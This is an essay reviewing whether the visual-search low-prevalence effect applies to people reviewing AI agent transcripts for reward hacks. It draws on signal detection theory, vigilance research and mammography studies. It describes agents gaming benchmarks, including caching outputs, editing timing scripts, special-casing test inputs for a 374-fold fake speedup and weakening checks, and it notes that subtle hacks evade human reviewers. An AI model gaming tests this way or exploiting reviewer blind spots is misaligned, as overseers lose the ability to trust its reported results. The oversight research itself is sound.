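# Do Rare-Target Effects from Visual Search Apply to Spotting Reward Hacks in Agent Transcripts?

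## What the question is and how missed targets are measured

People who search images for a target miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, prevalence being the share of items that contain a target, and they have studied it mostly with pictures such as luggage X-rays and mammograms. An AI agent, a language model that carries out a task by running commands and editing files, produces a transcript of its messages, reasoning, tool calls, code and outputs. Somebody may have to read that transcript and judge whether the agent did the task or gamed it. If most transcripts are clean, that reader is also looking for something rare. The image experiments alone cannot show whether the rarity makes the reader miss more, because a transcript is text, it can be very long, and the target has no fixed appearance.

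### An example: the cached benchmark

Suppose a developer asks an agent to speed up a function that evaluates a long polynomial. A benchmark script times the function by calling it a thousand times on the same array, and a test suite checks the outputs. The agent reads the script and adds a small lookup table to the function. The first call does the full computation and stores the answer in the table, and the other 999 calls look it up. The measured time drops sharply, and every test passes because the stored answers are correct. But for a user who calls the function on a new array each time, it runs slightly slower than before because of the added lookup.

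Real agents write caches of this kind. In *PerfAgent*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) manually reviewed speed-up patches that an automated detector had flagged on a benchmark of 100 tasks from Python libraries. Fourteen of the seventeen cases they describe are such caches, including one in a polynomial routine of the numerical library NumPy. Their base prompt asked for general improvements and warned against tuning to the specific inputs of the timing script. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that run on graphics processors, reports a similar case in which code stored correct results during the correctness check and replayed them during the timing loop.

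The reviewer sees an agent open the timing script, look for the slow step, perhaps remark on redundant computation, add a few lines of caching, run the tests and report a large speedup. Good engineers do all of these things, and a cache is the right answer when callers repeat their inputs. So the reviewer has to infer whether inputs repeat in real use or only in the timing loop, which the transcript may not show. To do that, the reviewer has to read the benchmark script, know something about how people use the function, and guess how much of the speedup would survive on new inputs.

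Other hacks are much easier to recognize. In a case from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), an agent with a similar assignment edited the timing script itself, cutting the number of repetitions from ten to two and adding 50 milliseconds to the baseline. In its reasoning trace, the agent called this simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm. A reviewer who notices the edit to that file has nearly everything needed to identify the hack. A case in *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) is of intermediate difficulty. The model GPT-5.5 had to write a fast version of ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The test inputs were all positive, so ReLU left them unchanged, and the model's code simply returned its input whenever the input matched the known test configuration. The measured speedup was 374-fold. To recognize this hack, a reviewer must know what ReLU does and that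 the test data contain no negative numbers.

Passing tests are weak evidence that an agent's code is free of hacks. Shetty and Jain (2025), in *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, describe an agent that had to detect whether a list of row numbers was consecutive. It replaced the full check with one that looked only at the first, middle and last entries. The list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 passes that check, and the program then returns the wrong rows, but the test suite contained no such list. Better tests close some of these gaps. The graders in *Multi-step SWE* (2026) generate inputs at grading time and use different ones for correctness and for speed, so a cache filled during the correctness check doesn't help in the speed test. Human readers are then likely to be left with the hacks that nobody foresaw when writing the tests.

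All of these are reward hacks, meaning behaviour that scores well on the measure of a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve. They arise because the measure is a proxy for the goal. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the example of passing unit tests, which is a proxy for working code. The word "reward" comes from training, and the US standards institute NIST uses the term for unintended solutions that earn high reward there. Common usage is wider. The evaluation group METR applies the term to any cheating on a task, though its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that a model under evaluation receives no reward for its score.

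It is not always clear what counts as a reward hack, which makes misses hard to count. Some agents wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist, and METR chose to count these attempts as hacks. In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) would credit a speedup only if the method still works under changed workloads, yet they accept that tuning a program to one fixed workload can be sound engineering. They combined hidden tests, measurement logs and transcript inspection with expert judgment, and a single performance expert reviewed the suspicious cases. If two competent experts would disagree about whether a case is a hack, it is unclear whether a reviewer who passes it has missed anything.

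### Hits, misses and the criterion

Suppose each transcript has a settled label, either containing a hack or clean. Flagging a transcript that contains a hack is a hit, passing it is a miss, and flagging a clean transcript is a false alarm. The miss rate is the share of transcripts with hacks that reviewers pass, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean transcripts that they flag, so changing the number of hacks doesn't by itself change either rate.

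Signal detection theory, a standard tool for studying judgments under uncertainty, splits these two rates into an ability and a policy. In the version that Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, set out, every item gives the observer some amount of evidence on a single scale. Clean items scatter around one average and targets around a higher one, both in bell curves of the same width. Sensitivity, written d′ ("dee-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the point on the scale above which the observer flags. It is zero at the midpoint between the averages, and a higher value means fewer flags. Both follow from the observed rates:

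d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reviewer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms therefore has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0.

Suppose that reviewer's miss rate rises from 16% to 31%. If false alarms have fallen to 7%, d′ is still 2 and c has risen to 0.5, so the reviewer tells hacks from clean work as well as before but is more reluctant to flag. If false alarms have risen to 31%, c is still zero and d′ has dropped to 1. The miss rate alone can't distinguish these two cases. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, criticise research on sustained attention for this reason, because many of its tasks report only how many targets people detect. They add that false alarms that start near zero have little room to fall,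 which makes the two explanations hard to tell apart.

### The best criterion when targets are rare

Where should a reviewer put the criterion? Assume that correct answers cost nothing and that the reviewer wants the lowest expected cost. Flagging then pays when the odds that the item contains a target exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Those odds are the odds before reading, p/(1−p) for prevalence p, multiplied by how much likelier the evidence is from a target than from a clean item. For the two bell curves above, that multiplier at evidence level x is e raised to the power d′x. Setting the two sides equal and solving for x gives the best criterion:

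c = ln[((1−p)/p) × (cost of false alarm / cost of miss)] / d′

Locke and Robinson give the general form, in which correct answers can also have payoffs. The results for a reviewer with d′ = 2 are as follows.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss | Best c | Targets missed | Clean items flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | same as a false alarm | 0 | 16% | 16% | 84% |
| 1% | same as a false alarm | 2.3 | 90% | 0.05% | 67% |
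| 1% | 99 times a false alarm | 0 | 16% | 16% | 5% |

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, this reviewer does best by missing 90% of targets. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain hacks. With c at 2.3, the reviewer misses about 90 hacks and raises about 5 false alarms, for a total of 95 errors. With c at 0, the reviewer would miss only 16 hacks but would wrongly flag about 1,570 clean transcripts. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, that weighting exactly cancels the rarity of hacks and the best criterion returns to zero, though only about one flag in twenty is then correct.

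Sensitivity matters more than the table suggests. If 1% of transcripts contain hacks, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, an ideal reviewer with d′ = 4, who finds hacks fairly blatant, misses about 20% of them. With d′ = 1, the best policy is to flag almost nothing. At 50% prevalence, these reviewers would miss 2% and 31% of hacks, respectively. So if transcript reviewers behave at all like this model, rarity should reduce detection of the cached benchmark far more than detection of the edited timing script.

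More misses at low prevalence need not be a perceptual failure, and the evidence from visual search fits this reading. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that observers set a much higher criterion when targets were rare. The standardised difference was 1.80, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. The difference in sensitivity was 0.13 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Smaller studies tended to report bigger criterion shifts, so the true average may be somewhat lower, though a shift of this size would probably remain after a fair amount of correction.

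The evidence is mixed on whether people adopt the best criterion. Koch and Perona (2009), in *Homo economicus in visual search*, varied both how often a target appeared and what observers earned or lost. Higher rewards for detection restored the detection of rare targets, much as in the last row of the table, and a model of reward maximisation predicted the results once it allowed for the non-linear way in which people value rewards. In many other experiments, people shift their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law*, note that people come closer to the optimum when target frequency changes than when rewards do, but often still shift too little. If our reviewer with d′ = 2 shifted only halfway to the best criterion at 1% prevalence,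 they would miss 56% of hacks instead of 90%.

The formula's result also depends on who judges how bad each error is. For a reviewer with a queue to clear, a false alarm may mean an hour of argument with an engineer, while a miss may never be discovered. The organisation that employs the reviewer may weigh the two errors quite differently. A criterion that is sensible for the reviewer can therefore be bad for the organisation, even if the reviewer sees and understands everything in the transcript.

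### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

A rising miss rate means that reviewers are treating the transcripts that contain hacks differently, but the share of correct flags can be low without any such change. The reviewer has the same sensitivity and criterion in the top and bottom rows of the table, yet the share of correct flags falls from 84% to 5% because the bottom row has 99 clean transcripts for every hack. Complaints that a monitor "mostly cries wolf" are therefore not evidence that people are missing more hacks. A low share of correct flags is also not always a defect. METR screened agent runs with two methods that both had a very high false-positive rate, and used them only to select a small set for manual review. Such a screen also makes hacks more common in what the next reader sees. In the bottom row, 5% of the flagged transcripts contain hacks, which is five times the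 original prevalence.

The vigilance decrement, psychologists' term for the fall in detection as a monitoring task goes on, is a separate effect. It is easily confused with the effect of low prevalence because the classic vigilance experiments use rare targets. But prevalence can be low from the first minute, and a reviewer can tire even when prevalence is 50%. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to compare different prevalences at the same point in a session, and early with late items at the same prevalence. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* also notes that vigilance experiments use signals that come and go, whereas a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on. A transcript stays in view too.

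### What transfer could mean

Saying that the low-prevalence effect "applies" to transcripts could mean three things of increasing strength. The weakest is that the effect has the same direction, so reviewers miss a larger share of hacks when hacks are rare. Even this could fail, because when clear examples of a category become scarce, people sometimes widen the category and flag more borderline items, a pattern known as prevalence-induced concept change. "Reward hack" is a blurry category, so reviewers have many borderline cases they could start to flag.

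A stronger claim is that the effect is the same size in transcripts as in visual search. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that cutting prevalence from 50% to 1% in an artificial baggage-screening task raised the miss rate four-fold. But miss rates are a poor unit for the comparison, because the same shift in criterion (c) multiplies them by different amounts depending on the reviewer's sensitivity (d′). Raising c from 0 to 1 increases misses from 16% to 50%, about three-fold, when d′ = 2, and from 2% to 16%, about seven-fold, when d′ = 4. Shifts in c are a fairer comparison, provided that the studies are also similar in how rare the targets are and in what the reviewers know about that.

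The strongest claim is that the same mechanism causes misses in visual search and transcript review. In visual search, rarity may raise the criterion, which is how much evidence a person needs before reporting a target. It may also lower the quitting threshold, which is how long a person searches before giving up and reporting no target. Either change could make a transcript reviewer miss more reward hacks. One reviewer might read the caching code, wonder about it and let it pass, while another might stop at the line reporting that all tests passed and never open the benchmark script. Both misses would count the same in the miss rate. However, a higher penalty for misses applies directly to the first reviewer's decision, while the second reviewer has no evidence to weigh until something makes them read further.

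## Visual search: why rare targets are missed

Psychologists have produced the low-prevalence effect with photographs of tools, luggage X-rays, mammograms and arrays of letters, but they agree less about its causes than about the effect itself. The causes matter for transcripts because some depend on how search experiments work. Someone who presses the same key every two or three seconds can miss a target in ways that someone who reads for ten minutes and then writes a verdict probably can't.

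### The laboratory experiments

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked 12 observers to look for tools in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. Observers could look at each picture for as long as they liked. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. Each observer saw 2,000 pictures at the lower prevalence, of which only about 20 contained a tool, so the 30% is based on about 240 tools across all observers.

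In another of their experiments, observers looked for several kinds of target at once. One kind appeared on 44% of trials, another on 10% and another on 1%, and about half of all trials contained a target. Observers missed 11% of the most common kind, 25% of the rarer kind and 52% of the rarest. So observers can miss a target because it is rare, even when they often find other targets. Similarly, if a quarter of transcripts contained an edited test file, reviewers would flag hacks often but might still overlook a rare one, such as a cached benchmark.

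Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, found a similar pattern in millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for banned items in luggage. The detection rate rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each halving of frequency lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 banned items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted these 27% of the time when they appeared. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time. However, the rare and common items were different objects, so part of this gap may come from differences in how hard they are to see.

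Tools in photographs are distinctive, and observers searching for them rarely report one that isn't there. With so few false alarms, a change in criterion is hard to tell from a change in sensitivity. In 2007, Wolfe and a larger group of colleagues switched to X-ray images of luggage, a harder search that produces false alarms as well as misses. As targets became rarer, misses rose and false alarms fell, while d′ stayed roughly constant, so the observers had raised their criterion. The group also tried seven ways to reduce misses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked. That method also raised false alarms, as a lower criterion would.

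### Mammograms in the clinic

About 3 in 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have it. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 cases with known diagnoses, half of them cancers, to the ordinary workload of a hospital screening service over nine months. This raised prevalence only to about 1%. Fourteen radiologists read these cases, one radiologist per case, and none reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in the laboratory over about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

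The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic readers had missed, so at least those seven were reasonably visible. Each of the other eight was found by at least one laboratory reader, but this is weaker evidence that they were visible, because each cancer had six chances to be found.

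A stricter criterion accounts for only part of this difference. Calculated from the pooled rates, the criterion (c) rises from −0.28 in the laboratory to 0.16 in the clinic, and sensitivity (d′) falls from 1.8 to 1.4. These figures are rough because they pool different readers. If the drop in sensitivity is real, the radiologists were also worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue in the clinic, perhaps because they searched less thoroughly.

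The shift in criterion was also small compared with the change in prevalence. The radiologists' criterion in the laboratory would be the best one if a miss were 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm, and their criterion in the clinic would be the best one if it were about 80 times as bad. Either they cared far more about misses when the patients seemed real, or they shifted less than the change in prevalence called for, as observers did in many other experiments.

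Evans and colleagues acknowledge that prevalence was not the only difference between the two settings. Filling the clinic's queue with cancers would have revealed the study, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would have required thousands of normal mammograms. They argue that poor motivation can't explain the misses in the clinic, since radiologists should try harder for what look like real patients. This seems right, but a false alarm in the laboratory didn't bring any woman back for further tests, which could have lowered the radiologists' criterion there regardless of prevalence. The study still comes closest in this literature to showing skilled reviewers missing rare targets in their ordinary work, and its result is in the direction predicted from the laboratory experiments.

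### The criterion shift across studies

The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues compared prevalences of 1% to 30% with prevalences of 40% to 60%. It found a large shift in criterion (g = −1.80) and no clear change in sensitivity (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). Here g is the value at the higher prevalence minus the value at the lower one, in standard deviations, so the negative value for criterion means that observers demanded more evidence when targets were rare. The interval for sensitivity is consistent with either a modest loss or a slight gain when targets are rare.

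A g of −1.80 is a difference of 1.80 standard deviations, where the standard deviation is roughly the spread of criteria from one observer to another, so it does not mean that c rose by 1.80. If that spread were 0.3, for example, c would rise by 0.54. An observer with a d′ of 2 and a criterion that started at zero would then miss 32% of targets instead of 16%.

The shift varied considerably in size between studies but was almost always in the same direction. Caruso and colleagues calculate that 95% of future studies of this kind should find an effect between −3.50 and −0.10. The shift grew by about 0.05 for each percentage point of difference between the two prevalences, and it was larger when observers learned after every trial whether they had been right. Professional searchers (radiologists and airport security officers) did not differ reliably from novices. There is therefore little reason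 to expect experienced engineers to be immune when they review transcripts, although their expertise is of a different kind.

Smaller studies found bigger shifts, possibly because small studies with weak results tended to go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are the likelier explanation, and they doubt that unpublished results could overturn the effect. They could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 effects that met their criteria. Feedback may also have enlarged the average shift, and many real reviewers don't get any. All of these studies are of visual search, so even the predicted range for future studies doesn't extend to text.

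### Four ways to miss a rare target

A higher c describes a pattern of answers, for which researchers have proposed four main mechanisms. All four raise the miss rate, but their other predictions differ.

| Mechanism | False alarms | Time spent on clean items | What happened to the missed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter criterion | Fall | Little change | The observer examined it and wanted more evidence |
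| Lower quitting threshold | Fall somewhat, or stay the same | Falls | The observer often never looked at it |
| Habitual key press | Fall | Falls | The observer noticed it too late |
| Failure to recognise | Stay the same or rise | No clear prediction | The observer looked at it without noticing it |

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed a model with two thresholds, a criterion for judging each item and a quitting threshold for the whole search. The observer examines items one at a time and gathers evidence about each. If the evidence for an item passes the criterion, the observer answers "present" and the search ends. Otherwise, the observer moves on to another item. Once the search has lasted long enough to reach the quitting threshold, the observer stops and answers "absent". When targets become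 rare, the criterion becomes stricter and the quitting threshold drops, so the observer needs more evidence for each item and also gives up sooner. The two thresholds are separate, so in principle one can move without the other.

Early quitting can look like a stricter criterion in the data, but it should lower d′ too. Suppose the reviewer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms (a d′ of 2 and a c of 0) starts giving up on half of all transcripts before reaching anything suspicious. Hits fall to 42% and false alarms to 8%. The formulas now give a c of 0.8 and a d′ of 1.2, even though the reviewer judges the evidence as before whenever they reach it.

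By this reasoning, the meta-analysis counts against early quitting as the whole explanation, because it found no clear change in sensitivity. But a problem with calculating d′ weakens this evidence. The formula breaks down when an observer makes no false alarms, so researchers replace the zero with a small rate that depends on the number of clean trials. An observer with no false alarms in 100 clean trials is given a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and one with none in 980 is given 0.05%. That difference alone raises d′ by 0.7. Experiments at low prevalence usually have more clean trials, so this correction could hide a real loss of sensitivity. Perfect hit rates can push the estimate the other way, and the net effect on the average is hard to guess.

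### Habitual key presses

In most of these experiments, an observer at low prevalence presses the "absent" key dozens of times in a row, and may start pressing it before registering a target. Fleck and Mitroff tested this idea in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). Ten observers could take back an answer by pressing another key during the next trial, and ten others could not. Both groups looked for tools among toys, fruit, clothing and birds, and tools appeared on 50%, 10% or 2% of trials.

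Observers who could not correct their answers missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools as prevalence fell. Those who could missed 4%, 10% and 10% after corrections. Their first answers were about as bad as the other group's, with 27% misses at the lowest prevalence, so they corrected well over half of those misses without being told they had made a mistake. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not affect errors when people can correct them. That is a little too strong, since a rise from 4% to 10% could easily fail to reach significance with ten observers. But in many of the misses, people had clearly seen the tool and accidentally gave the wrong response.

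The results also show how little a criterion shift says about its cause. For the group that could not correct, the average rates give a d′ of 3.7 at all three prevalences, while c climbs from 0.6 to 1.0 to 1.4. This looks like a textbook case of observers demanding more evidence, yet the other group's corrections suggest that most of the extra misses were slips. (The false-alarm rates behind these figures rest on between four and seven false alarms each, so the neatness is partly luck.)

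Slips do not explain the effect in harder searches. The prevalence effect remained when researchers offered the same option to people searching for guns and knives in realistic luggage images. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that slips matter much in radiology, where readers typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, whereas their observers took under three seconds per picture. Transcript reviewers are usually slower still, except when they clear a queue of short transcripts with a keyboard shortcut for "clean". An undo button should help those reviewers a good deal.

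### Searching less

There is good evidence that people search less when targets are rare. They answer "absent" faster, and eye-tracking shows that they look at fewer items before answering. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes one eye-tracking experiment at 10% prevalence in which observers had never looked at the target in 76% of their misses. But people also overlook some targets when targets are common, so this share of all misses doesn't show that early quitting causes 76% of the increase in misses.

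If early quitting were the main cause, the effect should shrink when quitting is impossible. Becker and colleagues had people watch letters drift across a screen for 24 minutes and press a key whenever they saw the target letter, with no separate trials to cut short. Other people searched still displays of the same letters. Together, the two groups found 48.4% of targets when the target appeared in 40% of the displays or equivalent stretches of time, and 43.5% when it appeared in 10%. The drop was about as large for moving letters as for still ones.

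This shows that a prevalence effect can occur without early quitting. It is weaker evidence that early quitting is unimportant elsewhere. The still displays stayed on screen for six seconds whatever the person did, so quitting early saved no time there either. The drop was also only about five percentage points, over a narrower range of prevalence than the one that produced a 23-point rise in misses in 2005. Early quitting may well account for much of the difference.

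Becker and colleagues prefer an explanation that starts before the observer examines anything closely. People take in the whole display at a glance, and each item gets a level of activation based on how much it stands out and how much it resembles the target. Only items above a certain level get a closer look. If that level rises when targets are rare, people examine fewer items and finish sooner, whether or not they have decided to quit. In a later eye-tracking experiment, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reduced misses by including occasional known targets. These drew attention to the features of those targets but changed neither the criterion nor the number of items people inspected, which fits the idea that what people pay attention to can change without a change in either.

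A transcript reader also has to choose what to look at closely. An edit to a file called "benchmark" may catch the eye much as a bright object does. The cached benchmark doesn't stand out, because a few lines of caching look like ordinary code. So if a reader became choosier about what to examine, the cache would probably be the first thing they skipped. But readers make this choice by understanding words, often over many minutes, and the experiments with letters can't show whether rarity affects it in the same way.

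### Looking without recognising

Even when people look at a target, they are more likely to dismiss it if targets are rare. This is probably partly because they use a stricter criterion. They may also spend too little time on each item for the evidence to build up, or their minds may wander.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a T among Ls and asked them after a quarter of the trials whether they had been thinking about the task. People whose minds had wandered missed more targets, and on trials with a target, minds wandered more often when targets were rare. In several of the statistical comparisons, prevalence added little once the model included mind wandering. Dewis and colleagues do not claim that prevalence has no effect of its own, and the response times support their caution. People answered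 "absent" faster when targets were rare but more slowly when their minds wandered, so mind wandering can't explain the faster answers. The study also did not manipulate mind wandering and relied on people's own reports of it, and someone who suspects they have just made a mistake may be more willing to say they weren't concentrating.

When people search by hand, it is easier to tell whether they failed to look at a target or failed to recognise it. In *Comparing target detection errors in visual search and manually-assisted search*, Solman, Hickey and Smilek (2014) had people look for targets among items spread out on a screen, or in heaps that they unpacked with a computer mouse. People missed more targets in both tasks when targets were rare. With the spread-out items, they often missed a target because they hadn't inspected everything. With the heaps, in more than 90% of misses they had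 moved the target without recognising it, and they did this more often when targets were rare. Solman and colleagues suggest that rare targets make people less diligent in general, and that the task determines which part of the search suffers.

In two more recent experiments, Dewis, Metcalf and colleagues (2026, *No stone unturned*) asked people to rotate virtual cubes to find a T on one of the faces. The T was present on 10% of trials for one group and 50% for the other. The group with the rarer target missed it more often, but on trials without a target, both groups uncovered about 95% of the hidden faces, took about as long and rotated the cubes at about the same speed. In more than 90% of each group's misses, the T was already visible or the person had rotated it into view. Dewis and colleagues attributed the extra misses to a stricter criterion for reporting a target. The effect appeared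 in both experiments, but it was weaker than in most visual searches, and the statistical support for it was moderate in one experiment.

Reading a transcript resembles these tasks in that the reader has to open files, scroll and expand outputs to uncover the evidence. People may feel obliged to go through all of it even when they expect to find nothing, as they did with the cubes. If so, reading time and scrolling would be poor measures of diligence. A reviewer might be logged opening the benchmark script and scrolling to the end, yet still not notice that the script passes the same array to the function a thousand times. Noticing this is harder than recognising a T because the reviewer also has to work out how the repetition affects the measured speedup.

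## Long watches: whether time on task matters for self-paced reading

A reviewer who reads transcripts all afternoon may miss hacks partly because they have been reading for so long. Detection falls over time in many laboratory monitoring tasks, and some employers have to limit how long people watch without a break. European airports, for example, may not keep a security officer on X-ray images for more than 20 minutes at a stretch. But the signals in most of the laboratory tasks appear only briefly, unlike the text of a transcript.

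### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more submarines the longer they were on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He had observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional jumps of two positions instead of one. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Later researchers found similar declines in many other tasks, and these declines were usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

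A half-hour break, a telephone call, or telling observers how they were doing could reduce or remove the decline. Klein and Feltmate (2025) note in their history of this research, in *The vigilance decrement*, that urging observers to pay attention had no effect.

An observer who looks away during a double jump can't go back to see it. Signals that last longer are easier to detect, though the benefit levels off at about four seconds. When the psychologist Donald Broadbent reviewed the field in 1971, he concluded that detection doesn't decline over time if the signals stay in view. This is encouraging for transcript review, because a reader whose attention lapses can scroll back, provided they notice the lapse.

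### Fast events and remembered standards

The decline is also steeper when events come quickly and when people must compare each one with a remembered standard. In 1979, Raja Parasuraman had people listen for rare targets among sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, so each sound contained everything they needed to decide. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Over 45 minutes, hits and false alarms fell in every group, but sensitivity (d′) fell only for people who heard 30 sounds a minute and had to remember the usual loudness.

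Transcript review has some of this memory load, because the reader must keep the purpose of the task in mind while reading the code. The event rate depends on what counts as an event. A reviewer who takes ten minutes per transcript judges six an hour, but if each transcript contains 200 commands, they also go through 20 commands a minute. Unlike Parasuraman's listeners, reviewers can slow down or reread the instructions.

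See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies in a 1995 meta-analysis. Sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions, by a standardised average of 0.73 (the median was 0.55). They distinguished sensory tasks, where the signal is a physical change such as a brighter light, from cognitive tasks, which use letters, digits or other symbols. Neither kind was immune, and the predicted decline depended on the other two features as well:

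| What people had to do | Sensory signals | Cognitive signals |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with a remembered standard | Decline grew from near zero at the slowest event rate to 1.0 at the fastest | Decline shrank modestly as events sped up |
| Judge from what was in front of them | Decline shrank modestly as events sped up | Decline grew from near zero at the slowest event rate to 0.5 at the fastest |

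This pattern gives no simple rule for text. One of the "cognitive" tasks was to pick out zeros from a stream of blurred digits, so "cognitive" here doesn't mean "like reading code". Event rates ran from 5 to 60 a minute, and if each whole transcript counts as one event, the rate would be far below that range.

Some of these falls in sensitivity may not be real, because a rising criterion can look like a loss of ability when false alarms are already near zero. Thomson and two colleagues demonstrated this in 2016 by asking people to watch for the names of four-legged animals among other words. Some of the other words named creatures without four legs, which tempted people into false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the calculation included all the other words, but when it included only the tempting ones, only the criterion had changed. Klein and Feltmate think this doesn't justify dismissing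 every reported loss of sensitivity, and other researchers have criticised the argument at length. Still, the task is closer to reading than watching a clock hand is, and the result suggests that people became more reluctant to report targets without getting worse at recognising them.

### Learning that targets are rare

People may become reluctant to report targets because they learn how rare targets are. In experiments by Colquhoun and Baddeley in the 1960s, people who had trained with frequent targets detected more in a later test than people who had trained with rare ones, whatever the target rate in the test. In 1969, they displayed a row of six disks every two seconds. One disk was slightly larger on between 2% and 36% of the displays. When targets were more common, people found more of them but also made more false alarms. As the session went on, the criterion for reporting a target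 rose a little, more so when targets were rare, while average sensitivity held steady.

In 1978, Craig analysed 30 published studies and argued that much of the decline comes from this kind of adjustment. People start by expecting more signals than there are, then report fewer until their reports roughly match the number that occur. If Craig is right, part of the vigilance decrement is a low-prevalence effect that develops as people learn how rare the signals are.

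A transcript reviewer would take much longer to learn that hacks are rare. Someone watching the disks saw 900 displays in half an hour, while a reviewer who takes ten minutes per transcript reads three. If 1% of transcripts contain hacks, this reviewer would need about 17 hours to read 100 transcripts and encounter, on average, one hack. Experience could therefore raise the reviewer's criterion over weeks without much visible change within an afternoon. A colleague's remark that "these are nearly all fine" could raise it immediately.

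### Depleted or bored

Researchers also explain the decline as exhaustion or as boredom. On the resource account, sustained attention draws on a limited mental capacity, and people detect less as it runs down. The effects of fast events and remembered standards fit this account, and people rate watches as mentally demanding. Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman found that blood flow to the brain falls along with detection. On the mindlessness account, a watch is too monotonous to hold people's attention, so it drifts and they miss targets.

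These accounts make opposite predictions about demanding reading. If capacity runs down, a reviewer should get worse fastest on intricate code that makes them hold many things in mind. If monotony causes the decline, intricate code should keep them alert, and they should do worst on long, repetitive logs or on the fortieth attempt at the same task.

Experiments with complex displays haven't settled the matter. Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although people missed many signals throughout. Jerison found a much steeper decline with three displays than with one. Loeb and colleagues found that a little extra mental demand helps but more hurts. In their editorial *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) still count the cause of the decrement among the field's central unsolved problems.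 Real transcripts probably contain some stretches that are too hard and others that are too dull, so both accounts could be right about different parts of the same file.

### Mammograms read in batches

Self-paced expert work is a better guide than the clock test. In England, two specialists independently examine each woman's screening mammograms, in batches of about 35 women. If both go through a batch in the same order and tire towards the end, they will both be at their worst for the same women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 360 readers and nearly 1.2 million women (*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, 2016). For half of the batches, the computer gave the second reader the cases in the opposite order to the first reader.

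Reversing the order made no difference to cancer detection. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women when they read in opposite orders and 0.87% when they read in the same order, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. A later analysis of individual readers found nearly identical odds of detecting a cancer in the first case and the fortieth. However, the share of women readers wanted to recall for more tests fell from 6.4% to 4.6% over those 40 cases.

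A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, but many readers go through several without stopping. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the trial's records to follow readers through up to 200 cases since their last break of at least 20 minutes, which took most of them over two hours. They also counted cancers diagnosed within three years of screening, which the original trial could not do. Over the 200 cases, the recall rate fell from 4.7% to 3.2% and the average time per case from 74 to 55 seconds. Cancer detection did not change significantly.

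That result is consistent with a modest loss. For every five additional cases, the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, this compounds to a fall of about 8%, with an interval from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 3%. An observational study of 610,104 women in Norway found a significant fall of about 5% over the first 100 cases. The English estimate for 100 cases is similar, a fall of about 4%, but it is not significant.

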